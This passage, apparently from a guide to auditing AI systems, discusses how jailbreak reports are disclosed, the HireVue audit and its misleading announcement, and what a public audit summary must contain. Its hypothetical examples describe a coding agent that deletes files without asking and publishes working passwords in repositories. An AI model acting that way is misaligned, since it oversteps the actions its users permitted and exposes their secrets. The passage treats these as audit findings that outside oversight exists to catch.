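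Both authors find such flaws professionally, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they would gain from better terms. Their main complaint is still sound. Keeping a flaw secret protects the public until the company fixes it, but afterwards it mostly protects the company. Researchers in ordinary software security traditionally waited a few months before publishing. Anthropic accepted a similar arrangement for jailbreaks of one of its models, Claude Fable 5, that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic hadn't extended the same terms to jailbreaks that help with weapons.

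Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently, tell every affected developer at once and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. But the plan depends on developers cooperating, and some may not want a written record of a danger they didn't fix.

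A developer can handle uninvited reports properly without waiting for a clearinghouse. Internal audit can enter them in the same register as the external auditor's findings, with the same ratings and deadlines. It should also tell the auditor about serious reports. If a student shows in month three that the coding agent can delete files without asking, the auditor may have to withdraw a conclusion that customers still rely on.

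### The HireVue audit

A company can give people the wrong impression of an audit report even when the published report is accurate. The best-known AI example is HireVue, which sells software that scores job applicants. Fortune (2021) reports that in 2019 a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's use of AI on video interviews was unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied doing anything illegal. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

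ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers fairness in one use of one HireVue product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA did not examine the assessments that HireVue customises for particular employers. "This was not a comprehensive audit", it wrote, and the case it chose was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA mainly conducted interviews, held discussions and read HireVue's documents. It found that the assessments it examined "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

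HireVue (2021) announced the result that January. It quoted that sentence but replaced the opening words, "The assessments", with "[HireVue] assessments", which could mean all of them. In the next sentence, HireVue mentioned early-career candidates but called this "a representative use case". A reader who saw only the announcement would have learned nothing about the custom assessments and would have believed the case was typical, which ORCAA had cautioned against assuming.

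Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit to get good press. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning careful analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

HireVue had a real defence. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied to VentureBeat that it had misrepresented anything. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to a wider audit and had not limited ORCAA's access. She said ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one case, which overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. HireVue had also made the report available, though VentureBeat found that people had to accept a legal agreement before reading it. No law had required an audit, and ORCAA gave the company credit for having one anyway.

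The narrow scope was sensible for a first audit. The announcement is harder to defend, because HireVue knew about the limits and could have stated them in one more sentence. The company may have sincerely thought the case was representative, but then it should have said that its auditor was less sure.

The audit led to at least one change in a product already on sale. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, and the gap in those rates closed. ORCAA did not publish the scores these applicants then received, so readers cannot tell whether the change left them better off.

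ORCAA listed this and other steps as done, in progress or planned, but stated that it had accepted HireVue's word for their status. This means nobody outside the company had checked the fixes.

O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. An audit contract should let the auditor correct the client in public, and should require any advertisement that quotes the report to include a sentence by the auditor on the audit's scope. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, suggested the broader remedy of making companies disclose audit reports as listed companies disclose their accounts.

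### What a public summary must contain

Brundage and colleagues would have every audit report set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A customer who sees only the summary needs these in short form, along with some facts that a company might prefer to leave out:

1. The exact version and settings the auditor tested, the dates, and what it left out and why.
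2. Who chose and paid the auditor, and any other ties between them.
3. The criteria, the level of assurance, and any access that the company refused or gave too late.
4. The auditor's conclusion in its own words, including its reservations.
5. Each serious finding, with its rating, the numbers behind it and any objection from the company.
6. The state of each fix, and whether the auditor, internal audit or only the builders checked it.
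7. What the company redacted, and whether the missing text would change a reader's view.
8. The changes that would make the conclusion out of date, and where to report a new flaw.

For the invented agent, three sentences could cover the fifth and sixth items. "Build 41 published working passwords in 7 of 200 repositories. We rated this finding high, but the developer considers it moderate because its optional scanner would have caught six of the seven cases. Build 42 published working passwords in 1 of 200 repositories, and the developer has released it without the ability to publish code."

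Published results need to include the number of people whose demographic data is missing. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 bias audits published under New York City's hiring law and found that many were hard to interpret because applicants' race or sex was unknown. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84, which is above the usual warning level of 0.8. But if the tool also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the ratio would be (42 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.50, or 0.70.

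Crashed test runs can hide failures in the same way. Suppose an auditor sees 12 deletions in 4,800 completed runs of the coding agent, and another 200 crashed before anyone could grade them. The summary could truthfully give a rate of 0.25%. If the agent had deleted a file in every crashed run, the rate would be 212 ÷ 5,000, or 4.2%. That is unlikely, but a reader who knows about the 200 crashes can ask what caused them.

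The summary should also stay at a permanent web address, alongside every earlier version. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had finished checking their data, and they had to leave it out of their study because they hadn't saved a proper copy.
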